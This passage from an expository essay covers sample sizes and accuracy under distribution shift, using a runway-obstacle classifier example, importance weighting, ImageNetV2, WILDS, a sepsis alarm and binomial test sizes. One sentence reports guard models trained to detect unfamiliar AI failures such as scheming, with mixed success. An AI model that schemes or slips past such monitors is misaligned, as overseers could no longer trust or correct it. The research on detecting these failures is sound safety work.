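where opt is the lowest training error in the class and $\lambda$ is the best joint error. Suppose that the best linear classifier is wrong on one image in 10,000, both in the archive and in operation. Then opt is 0.01% and $\lambda$ is 0.02%, and dividing their sum by 0.005 gives 6%, which already exceeds the target. The sample size in this version grows with $1/\rho^2$, so the shift multiplies it by 40,000. A few wrong labels in the archive could make the guarantee worthless.

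The developer also has to know the weight ratio. In the runway example, the ratio follows from the assumption that only the share of night images changes. Without an assumption like this, a finite sample cannot establish the ratio, because the ratio, like the $L^1$ distance, depends on every possible set of inputs.

### Giving rare images more weight

A developer who knows how the two distributions differ can correct for the difference. The density ratio $w(x)$ of an input is how many times more often it occurs in operation than in training. On the runway it is 200 for night images and about 0.8 for day images. Importance weighting multiplies the cost of each mistake by the density ratio of the input:

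$$\text{weighted error}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq y_i]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. In a sample of 100,000 archive images, the classifier that fails at night makes about 100 mistakes. Each counts 200 times, so the weighted error is 20%, which is the classifier's true error in operation. Under covariate shift, the weighted error is correct on average for every fixed classifier, because multiplying an input's frequency in training by its density ratio gives its frequency in operation.

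For a particular sample it may be well off. The number of night images among the 100,000 could easily be 80 or 120, and the weighted error of the same classifier would then be 16% or 24%. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that this noise depends on the average squared weight,

$$d_2=\mathbb{E}_{D}[w(x)^2]$$

For the runway, $d_2$ is $0.001\times200^2+0.999\times0.8^2$, or about 40.6. If $M$ is the largest weight and the class contains $|H|$ functions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function satisfies

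$$\text{operating error}\;\le\;\text{weighted error}+\frac{2M\ln(|H|/\delta)}{3m}+\sqrt{\frac{2d_2\ln(|H|/\delta)}{m}}$$

This formula requires 2.5 million archive images to check one finished classifier to within a percentage point. Without a shift, $M$ and $d_2$ are both 1 and the requirement falls to 60,000. Covering every runway classifier that a computer can store in 352 bits requires 207 million images with the shift and 5 million without it. Weighting multiplies the sample size by about 42 in both cases, far less than the factor of 40,000 in the unweighted theorem for imperfect classes.

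Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound. If the class contains a function that is wrong on every input, then with a small but fixed probability some function's weighted error is off by at least $\sqrt{(d_2-1)/(4m)}$. For 100,000 archive images, this is about one percentage point. A tighter proof therefore could not eliminate the dependence on $d_2$.

The effective sample size is the number of examples divided by $d_2$. By this measure, 100,000 archive images are equivalent to about 2,460 images from operation. That figure is too high for estimating how often the classifier fails at night, because 2,460 operating images would contain about 490 night images and the archive sample contains only about 100. For this purpose, the archive sample is equivalent to only about 500 operating images, which would also contain about 100 night images.

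The developer can get those 500 images from the archive sample by keeping all of the roughly 100 night images and a random 0.4% of the day images, which is about 400. The result is an i.i.d. sample from the operating distribution, so all the ordinary bounds apply to it. Cortes and colleagues call the method wasteful because it keeps, on average, only one example in $M$.

Under many shifts, the weights have no upper limit. For example, a measurement might follow a bell curve around zero in both distributions, with a standard deviation of 1 in training and 10 in operation. Training examples far from zero are very rare but have enormous weights. Cortes and colleagues calculate that the most extreme of $m$ examples has a weight of the order of $m^{0.99}$, so a handful of examples determines which classifier is selected in training. They still obtain a guarantee when $d_2$ is finite, which for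 bell curves means that the standard deviation in training is more than about 0.71 times that in operation. The gap then shrinks as $m^{-3/8}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes more than six times as many examples, rather than four times as many.

They also simulated a two-dimensional problem on either side of this limit. Weighted training soon found a good classifier when the training spread was 0.75 times the operating spread, but at 0.3 times its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples.

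Developers often cap large weights to reduce noise, but capping makes the weighted error incorrect on average. If the runway developer capped the weights at 20, the classifier that fails at night would appear to have an operating error of about 3% at most, because its night mistakes would contribute only 2%. In the simulation, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Averaging the weights within groups of similar size worked better in the same simulation.

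All of these results assume that the density ratios are known. If the developer expects 10% night images in operation and the true share is 20%, each night mistake counts half as much as it should, and a larger archive does not correct this weighting error.

### Deep networks can ignore the weights

Importance weighting affects training only if the classifier has to get some training examples wrong. The weights then determine which mistakes add the least to the weighted error. A network that gets every training example right has a weighted error of zero under any weights.

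Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested weighting in practice by training networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs. They counted mistakes on one animal up to 256 times as much as mistakes on the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weightings. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting and differed only in their random starting values.

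The weights also had little effect when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, because the network could still fit all the images. The effect also faded in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases, but only after more than 100 passes through the training data. Developers typically train that model for three or four passes, so the weights would still matter in ordinary use, and how much would depend on when training stops.

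The reason is the loss function. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which falls roughly exponentially as the model becomes more confident in the right answer but never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every example right, gradient descent keeps lowering the loss by making the classifier's parameters larger, and the examples closest to the boundary come to account for most of the loss. The boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) showed that this happens whatever the importance weights are, and extended the theory to nonlinear networks. Giving an example a weight of 200 is equivalent to putting 200 copies of it in the same place, so it does not move the maximum-margin boundary.

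This also fits what Byrd and Lipton found about remedies. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored part of the effect of importance weighting, probably because it stops the parameters from growing. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, has no such penalty and did not help. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, restored some of the effect for unclear reasons. Byrd and Lipton object that the influence of the importance weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which nobody knows how to choose for that purpose. Removing examples of one class, however, clearly changed the networks' predictions.

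In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replied that the cause is the exponential shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. They used a loss that falls more slowly, as a power of the confidence. For linear classifiers, they proved that the boundary with this loss depends on the importance weights even when the classifier fits every example. They also analysed a case in which one class is rare in training but both are equally common in operation. In that case, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8, while the error with the new loss goes to zero as the sample grows.

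To prove this, Wang and colleagues used the cube of the usual weight. For a class 200 times rarer than the other, the weight is 8 million instead of 200. In experiments with networks, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes other methods that adjust the weights during training to make networks more robust. Weights chosen in these ways are no longer density ratios, so the weighted error no longer estimates the operating error.

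Wang and colleagues argue convincingly in their reply that weights can influence a large network. This does not change the sample size needed, because an archive with 100 night images contains the same information about night under any loss function.

### Rules that use few features

To get a guarantee when the weight ratio is zero, Aaronson and colleagues assume that only a few features matter. A feature is one component of the input, such as one of the runway measurements, and a rule is $k$-sparse if it depends on at most $k$ of the $n$ features. Suppose that a $k$-sparse rule $f$ gives the correct answers, and that training returns a $k$-sparse classifier $h$ that fits every example. Let $A$ be the set of features that $f$ or $h$ uses. If the features in $A$ have the same joint distribution in training and in operation, the operating error is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least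 $1-\delta$, provided that

$$m\;\ge\;C\,\frac{d_k+k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

Here $d_k$ is the VC dimension of the allowed rules on $k$ given features, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The proof uses the fact that whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features in $A$. If those features have the same distribution in training and operation, disagreement is equally probable in both, so the operating error equals the training error. All other features can change in any way, so a change in the red pixel doesn't affect the error of a network that ignores it.

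The term $k\log n$ accounts for the extra samples needed to search for the right features, and it is small. The paper bounds the VC dimension of the sparse class by $4d_k+10k\ln n$. For linear classifiers that use 10 out of 1,000 measurements, this bound is about 735, and the closed formula of Blumer and colleagues gives 6.1 million images for a 1% error. With 10 out of a million measurements, it gives 11.8 million.

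In the runway example, the theorem would help if an obstacle's outline determined the correct answer and had the same measurements by day and by night. A classifier that used only the outline would then work at night even if the archive had no night images. If $f$ or $h$ also uses brightness, the joint distribution of the features in $A$ differs between day and night. Aaronson and colleagues cover this case by applying the weight ratio to the features in $A$ alone. For brightness that ratio is 0.005, so the classifier still needs the extra images.

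An experiment with US census data from 2024 illustrates the idea. A model was trained on data from 81,451 people in California to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then tested on 58,797 people in Texas. The experiment varied a penalty that controls how many of the 711 available columns the model uses.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
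|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on the two income groups. The models with 102 and 702 columns are almost equally accurate on Californians, so a test on the training distribution would give no reason to prefer either. On Texans, their accuracies differ by more than nine points.

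The experiment supports the theorem only loosely. Accuracy in Texas fell from 82.9% to 77.3% as the model grew by only 30 columns, from 672 to 702. The weaker penalty also lets the model put larger weights on the columns it already uses, which may explain much of the drop. Aaronson and colleagues present the result as an association because they did not verify the theorem's condition.

That condition is hard to verify in general. Unlabelled operating data can reveal whether the distribution of each feature the classifier uses has changed, which is what they measured. But the theorem is about the joint distribution of the features, and 20 yes-or-no features already have about a million combinations. It also covers the features that the correct rule uses, and nobody knows that rule. In the census example, these would include everything that determines a person's income.

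When a network's inputs are pixels, few of them are individually irrelevant, so Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs. The distributions then have to match only on those sums. However, the VC dimension now grows in proportion to $n$ rather than $\log n$, even for rules that use a single sum, because every linear classifier is such a rule. The extension therefore lets a guarantee cover more kinds of shift, but irrelevant inputs no longer add only a few samples to the number required.

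### What labelled operating images are worth

So far the developer has had labels only for archive images. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analysed how to combine a large labelled sample from training with a small one from operation. Their learner minimises

$$\alpha\cdot(\text{error on operating sample})+(1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{error on training sample})$$

Raising $\alpha$ makes the result depend more on the small operating sample and less on the archive, which increases the noise but reduces the bias from the shift. The best value follows from the VC dimension $d$, the two sample sizes, and $A$, here the best joint error plus half the distance between the distributions.

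For the runway, where $d$ is 11 and $A$ is 0.199, the formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 2.5% with 100 operating images and 100,000 archive images. Each operating image counts as much as about 25 archive images. Once there are more than $d/A^2$ operating images, about 278 here, the best $\alpha$ is 1, and the learner should ignore the archive however large it is. In the paper's own example, with $d=1{,}601$ and $A=0.715$, this threshold is about 3,130 operating examples.

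These numbers leave out the constants and logarithms in the underlying theorem. If those are included and there are 200,000 images in total, the runway developer would need about 119,000 operating images before ignoring the archive. The general pattern did appear in experiments where a model had to decide whether clothing reviews were positive. Once the model had enough labelled clothing reviews, adding reviews of other products no longer helped.

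Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, consider this approach too pessimistic, since it implies that training data can never reduce the error below a floor set by the distance. They compare excess errors instead, meaning how far a function's error lies above the lowest in the class. The transfer exponent is the smallest $\kappa$ for which some constant $C$ satisfies, for every function in the class,

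$$C\cdot(\text{excess training error})\;\ge\;(\text{excess operating error})^{\kappa}$$

In the runway example, if some linear classifier is always right, $\kappa$ is 1 and $C$ is 200. An archive image is then worth about 1/200 of an operating image at any sample size. A sample of 100,000 archive images is worth about 500 operating images, as before, and a sample of 32 million is worth about 160,000. More archive data keeps helping, however much the developer already has.

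An exponent $\kappa$ above 1 is worse than any constant factor. It occurs, for example, when training examples become increasingly rare towards the boundary between the two answers, as in an archive with many large obstacles but hardly any of borderline size. According to *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), $n$ training cases are worth about $n^{1/\kappa}$ operating cases, ignoring constants. With $\kappa=2$, 100,000 archive images are worth about 316 operating images, and matching twice as many operating images takes four times as many archive images.

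The exponent can also be below 1. If the archive consists mainly of borderline cases, learning the boundary takes fewer archive images than operating images. The exponent can be 1 even when the two distributions do not overlap. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, where every operating input is a rescaled version of a training input. The weight ratio is zero, but rescaling an input never changes such a classifier's answer, so it errs on an operating input exactly when it errs on the matching training input.

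Their main result is that, up to constants and logarithms, a learner can do as well as any learner could by using only the more informative of the two samples. Which sample that is depends on $\kappa$, which the developer does not know. A learner can avoid needing $\kappa$ by choosing, among the functions that do nearly as well as possible on the operating sample, the one with the lowest error on the training sample. If the best function for training is not also the best for operation, using the training sample alone leaves an error that more training data cannot remove.

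Hanneke and Kpotufe also describe how to buy labels at close to the lowest possible cost. The developer buys batches from both distributions, doubles the budget each round, and stops as soon as either sample is sufficient. The developer also uses unlabelled operating images to check whether the functions that still fit the archive agree in operation. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe the procedure as theoretical and do not specify its constants, so it does not give a budget in advance. For a runway classifier that fits every image, the formula of Blumer and colleagues gives a rough budget of 91,000 labelled images from operation or 32 million from the archive. The operating images cost less in total unless each one costs more than about 350 times as much to collect and label as an archive image.

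## What measured shifts do to accuracy, and whether more data helps

The figure of 32 million archive images depended on knowing that only the share of night images would change. Developers rarely know this much about a real shift, so researchers have measured the effect on accuracy directly by testing finished models on labelled data from a second source.

### A second ImageNet test set

ImageNet, a collection of photographs, was for years the main test of image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test images, called ImageNetV2, and tried to match the original distribution as closely as possible. They took photographs uploaded in a similar period to the same website, Flickr, and gave online workers the original labelling instructions.

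Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the rise in error into three parts. With $S$ and $D$ for the old test set and its distribution, and $S'$ and $D'$ for the new ones,

$$L_{S'}-L_S=(L_{S'}-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_D)+(L_D-L_S)$$

The first bracket is sampling noise, which is at most about one point for 10,000 images. The last is the effect of reusing the old test set, on which researchers had tuned their models for almost a decade. If reuse were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Accuracy on the new images closely followed a formula:

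$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2\%$$

This leaves the middle bracket, distribution shift. Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, so the new test set was probably only slightly harder. They had tried hard to avoid such a shift, but it lowered accuracy by eleven times the error that the runway developer tolerates.

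Some later models do better. One is CLIP, which was trained on captioned images and can classify an image "zero-shot", meaning without any training on ImageNet, by comparing it with a written description of each class. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports CLIP's scores before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) gives scores for DINOv3-B, and the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for Seed-ViT, another zero-shot model.

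| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Prediction of the 2019 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 68.3% | 61.9% | 55.6% |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| DINOv3-B | 83.6% | 74.9% | 72.6% |
| Seed-ViT, zero-shot | 83.6% | 77.6% | 72.6% |

Seed-ViT loses 6 points of accuracy, compared with almost 11 for the best model of 2018. The two zero-shot models exceed the accuracy the formula predicts by the widest margins. Fine-tuning made CLIP more accurate on both test sets but brought it back to within two points of the predicted accuracy.

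### Ten shifts from practice

ImageNetV2 measures one mild shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications, such as new hospitals, cameras or countries. It compares how standard models trained on each dataset score with and without the shift. The table shows six of the ten.

| Task | What changes | Without the shift | With the shift |
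|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals in camera-trap photos | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detect tumour tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Find wheat heads in field images | Continent | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Detect toxic comments | Average against worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Classify land use from satellites | Year, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Complete program code | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 |

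The scores are percentages, but the measure differs from task to task, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

Accuracy can also drop because the new cases are harder. For instance, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder for any model to count. To rule this out, Koh and colleagues kept the North American test images fixed and changed the training data. A model trained on European images alone scored 49.6, and one whose training set also included North American images scored 63.3, so the 13.7-point difference must come from the training data. For the tumour task, they compared images from different hospitals, so that drop may include a difference in difficulty.

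Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance for WILDS, so it cannot be used to estimate how often shifts do harm. They left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations. They also tried three training methods designed for shifts, which mostly did no better than ordinary training. The exception was toxic comments, where the best method raised the worst group's accuracy from 56% to 70%.

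Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. Morelli and colleagues' best fine-tuned CLIP model scores 49.6 on familiar cameras and 38.1 on new ones, a gap of 11.5 points, down from 16. On satellite images, it reaches 42.8% in the worst region.

The tumour gap reappeared when *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the standard training. The model learned from 302,436 image patches from three hospitals. It correctly classified 96.6% of 33,560 other patches from those hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the other two hospitals. The patches are not independent, because all 455,954 in the collection come from 50 slides. If they were, the test-set formula would limit the sampling error at the training hospitals to about 0.7 points.

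### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

Epic Systems sells a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, was 0.63 (±0.01). Guessing gives 0.5. The model raised an alarm for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

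Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* shows that different patients explain only part of the difference. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded any score that came after treatment had begun. By this definition, the model had been trained to predict the wrong outcome, and adding more patients labeled the same way would not have helped.

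Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so a validation at one site would have been a poor guide to another. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, and only Michigan's result was slightly below that range. But even though every site had fine-tuned the model, the alarm threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get far more false alarms.

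The result also depends on what counts as one case. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the new version had an AUC of 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately.

### Accuracy on a line

The regular pattern in ImageNetV2 suggests that developers could predict accuracy after a shift from accuracy before it. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one, the models lay close to a line for many shifts. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on the satellite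 images.

The fit was best after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the value that has that share of a standard bell curve's area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

The distance bounds of the earlier sections do not predict such a line. They limit how far the two accuracies can be apart, so they allow a precise forecast only if the two are nearly equal. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line can arise anyway. The inputs of each class form a round cloud in many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves their centres in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one a linear classifier uses, so the movement hardly affects its answers. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the probit transformation,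 this gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on }D')\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on }D)$$

In the most important experiment for sample sizes, Miller and colleagues trained networks on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Networks trained on more images were more accurate on both the old and the new test set, but all of them fell on the same line when accuracy on the new set was plotted against accuracy on the old. More data from the same source therefore helped under the shift only as much as it helped without one.

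### Where the line disappears or reverses

On the tumour images, accuracy at the training hospitals had no linear relationship with accuracy at the new one. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Some of these models differed only in their random starting values. Much of the variation remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs.

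Even simple random noise can break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in all directions to the CIFAR-10 test images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, the line accounted for 93%. This agrees with their cloud model, which requires the clouds to keep the same shape.

A linear relationship between original and shifted accuracy under one shift is not evidence of one under another. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) found a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but only about 0.6 between accuracy on ImageNet and on test sets of artistic renditions, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. Fine-tuning can also move original and shifted accuracy in opposite directions. Morelli and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning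 raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3% to 81.3% but lowered it on the artistic renditions from 77.7% to 71.3%.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the pattern can reverse across a set of models, so that the more accurate models before the shift are the less accurate ones after it. Wrong labels in the training data combined with many irrelevant features can cause this. To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on irrelevant details of that example. This may do little harm on the training distribution, but it can cause many errors once those details change. Label noise is common in real datasets, so the reversal could also occur in practice.

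### What a line would add to a sample-size argument

Suppose a developer has established a probit line for the runway with a slope of 0.7, the value that Miller and colleagues used in a simulation. A classifier that is 99% accurate on archive images would then be about 94.8% accurate in operation. To reach 99% in operation, its archive error would have to fall from 1% to about 0.045%. If the learning curve falls as $m^{-0.43}$, as in the earlier MNIST example, the developer would need roughly 1,400 times as many archive images.

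This forecast could show early on that collecting more of the same images will not be enough. It is weaker as evidence for a safety claim, because establishing the line takes several models and labelled operating data, and the same data could be used to test the final model directly. The line is therefore mainly useful for planning the next round of training.

Safety targets also usually lie beyond the range in which anyone has checked the line. Recht and colleagues fitted theirs to models with 21% to 83% accuracy on ImageNet. Under their formula, even a model with a perfect score on the old test set would score only 90.8% on the new one. If the line is instead fitted on the probit scale, the second accuracy approaches 100% as the first does. Both lines fit the observed models well, but enough data could close the gap only if the probit line holds.

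The runway classifiers need not follow a line. The one that fails at night and the one that errs only by day are equally accurate on the archive, but their accuracy in operation differs widely. A fitted line, like a scaling law, also provides no failure probability $\delta$.

Some methods try to forecast accuracy on unlabeled operating data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses how often pairs of models give the same answer, which often follows its own linear trend. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten forecasting methods on 29 shifted datasets. Many ranked models well on artificially corrupted images, but fewer than half worked well when the shift came from how people had collected the data. The shift in ImageNetV2 is closer to the second kind.

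### The amount of data and its variety

If more data from the same source only moves a model along its line, the developer needs something that lifts it above the line. CLIP was an early example of a model above the line, but it also had far more training images than ordinary classifiers, learned from captions instead of class labels, and used a different loss function. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang and colleagues ruled out all three differences as the main cause of its robustness. Replacing ImageNet photographs with YFCC, a broader collection from the web, changed robustness substantially. They conclude that CLIP's robustness depends mostly on which images it was trained on.

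*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question, but it also reports that comparisons are misleading unless they control for the training data.

Other fields show a similar benefit from variety. *Mitigating Simulator Dependence in AI Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization* (2026) trained models to estimate a property of the early universe from simulated observations. When the training data came from one simulator, the average squared error on data from other simulators was 0.32. It fell to 0.17 with two simulators and 0.13 with three. The models still did clearly better on the simulators they had trained on.

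More variety in the training data may also hardly help until it passes a threshold. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to work out a rule from examples in their input. Each rule corresponded to a direction in space, and training covered only directions within a certain angle of a central one. The networks handled the remaining directions only once that angle reached about 120 degrees. This threshold was nearly the same for networks with two, three and ten layers.

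Adding a training condition can also lower a model's score. In the driving experiments of *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), training on two conditions instead of one raised the score in an unfamiliar urban setting from 60.6% to 70.1%, but training on three lowered the score in one seasonal condition from 99.1% to 94.1%. The study found that more data helped on average, but selected examples of difficult conditions could partly replace it.

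A developer making a sample-size claim therefore has to count the unit that varies. The tumour model had over 300,000 training patches but only three training hospitals. A claim about new hospitals would need a random sample of hospitals, each counted as one case. Three would not be enough, because a model that failed at half of all hospitals would still work at all three one time in eight.

### Large models in 2025 and 2026

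Language models that do better on familiar data tend to do better on unfamiliar data too. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore controls for this effect before testing whether success on one shifted test set predicts success on another. Training on more varied data has helped language models less reliably than image classifiers. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained guard models, which check other models' output for unsafe behaviour, on more varied safety data. The guard models got better at detecting some unfamiliar kinds of failure, such as scheming, but not others, and some results got worse. This held across model families and sizes.

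In *AdaLoop*, Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a wide gap between accuracy on familiar and shifted data despite a large training set. They generated 600,000 visual puzzles, such as mazes and counting tasks, and fine-tuned three models that take both images and text. They then tested the models on new puzzles of the same kind and on a shifted set with larger grids, new generation rules or a new appearance. The best fine-tuned model solved 75.2% of the puzzles of the same kind and 43.9% of the shifted ones.

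Han and colleagues tested nine fine-tuned models, from three model families and three training methods. All nine fall within about two points of a single probit line relating accuracy on familiar puzzles to accuracy on shifted ones. A model on that line would need about 99.3% accuracy on the familiar puzzles to solve 90% of the shifted ones.

The shifted puzzles seem to be partly just harder, since leading models that weren't fine-tuned on them also scored lower. On a tenth of the test puzzles, Gemini 4 Argon fell from 86.1% to 74.7%, GPT-6 Astra from 82.2% to 71.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 62.8% to 40.0%. But all three are above the line of the fine-tuned models, the first two by almost 20 points. As with zero-shot CLIP, their accuracy comes from broader training rather than from examples from the test's source.

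## How many test cases a rare failure needs

All the accuracies in the last section came from running finished models on labelled test cases. A finished model is a single fixed function, so the number of cases needed to measure its error does not depend on the model's size. About 18,400 images were enough to measure the runway classifier's error to within one percentage point. Safety targets are usually much stricter, and the number of cases they require depends on whether the developer wants to measure the error or only to show that it is small.

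### Measuring an error and ruling one out

Suppose the runway target is now an error of at most 0.1%, again with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the error to within 0.1 percentage points takes $\ln(2/0.05)/(2\times0.001^2)$, or about 1.8 million images.

Showing that the error is below 0.1% can take far fewer. The calculation that gave 299 cases for an error of 1% works for any tolerance $\epsilon$. The probability of getting through $n$ independent images without a mistake, $(1-\epsilon)^n$, falls to $\delta$ when

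$$n\;=\;\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For the runway, this is 2,995 images. At 95% confidence the logarithm is almost exactly 3, so the required number is about 3 divided by the tolerated error. The pedestrian detector of Delseny and colleagues, which may miss one pedestrian in a million, would need 3 million test cases without a miss. Their VC bound required a quadrillion examples for a looser tolerance.

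This is the same difference between $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\epsilon^2$ that separated the VC bounds. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) describes it as a general trade-off. Much of the difference disappears when errors are rare. If the true error is close to 0.1%, about 4,000 images measure it to within 0.1 points. But an estimate that could be off by its own size is of little use, and measuring the error to within a fifth of its size takes about 96,000 images.

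If the classifier makes a few mistakes, the exact binomial calculation still gives a limit. With $k$ mistakes allowed, $n$ has to be large enough that a classifier with a true error of $\epsilon$ would rarely make so few:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{n-i}\;\le\;\delta$$

| Mistakes allowed | Images needed | Chance that a classifier with a true error of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
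| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 77% |

The shortest test is also the hardest to pass. A classifier with half the tolerated error rate fails it more than three times out of four. To have a 75% chance of passing, a classifier needs an error rate of about 0.01%.

The developer has to choose a row before testing. A developer who plans a test that allows no mistakes, finds one, and then extends the test to 4,740 images gives a bad classifier a second chance to pass. Under this procedure, a classifier with a true error of exactly 0.1% would pass with a probability of about 7.6%, not 5%.

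### How a test set loses its value

Reusing the test images also makes it more likely that a bad classifier will pass by luck. If the developer tests 20 candidates and keeps one that makes no mistakes, the requirement rises from 3,000 to about 6,000 images. The same number is enough for 20 successive repairs of one model if an outside tester reports only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. The developer then learns from the test images only that every earlier version failed, so the repair plan can lead to at most 20 different models.

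If the tester also reveals which images the model got wrong, the developer can fix just those errors, so a second test on the same images proves little. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) add in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run of the repaired program without failure can give confidence that it has not. A retrained network therefore has to be tested on a new, full-size sample.

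A developer can test several claims about one model on the same sample, but this can raise the chance of a misleading result. In Blohm's example, a system's pressure should stay below a limit. If the developer tests a second limit on the same readings and treats the two as unrelated, the probability that at least one result is misleading doubles. A better method uses the highest of 2,995 readings. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of future readings will exceed it, so the same is true of every higher limit. For richer families of claims, Blohm uses a bound with the VC dimension of the family instead of the model's. With about 78,000 test images, the runway developer could look at the results and then pick any range of brightness in which the classifier made no mistakes. Mistakes in that range would make up less than 0.1% of all cases.

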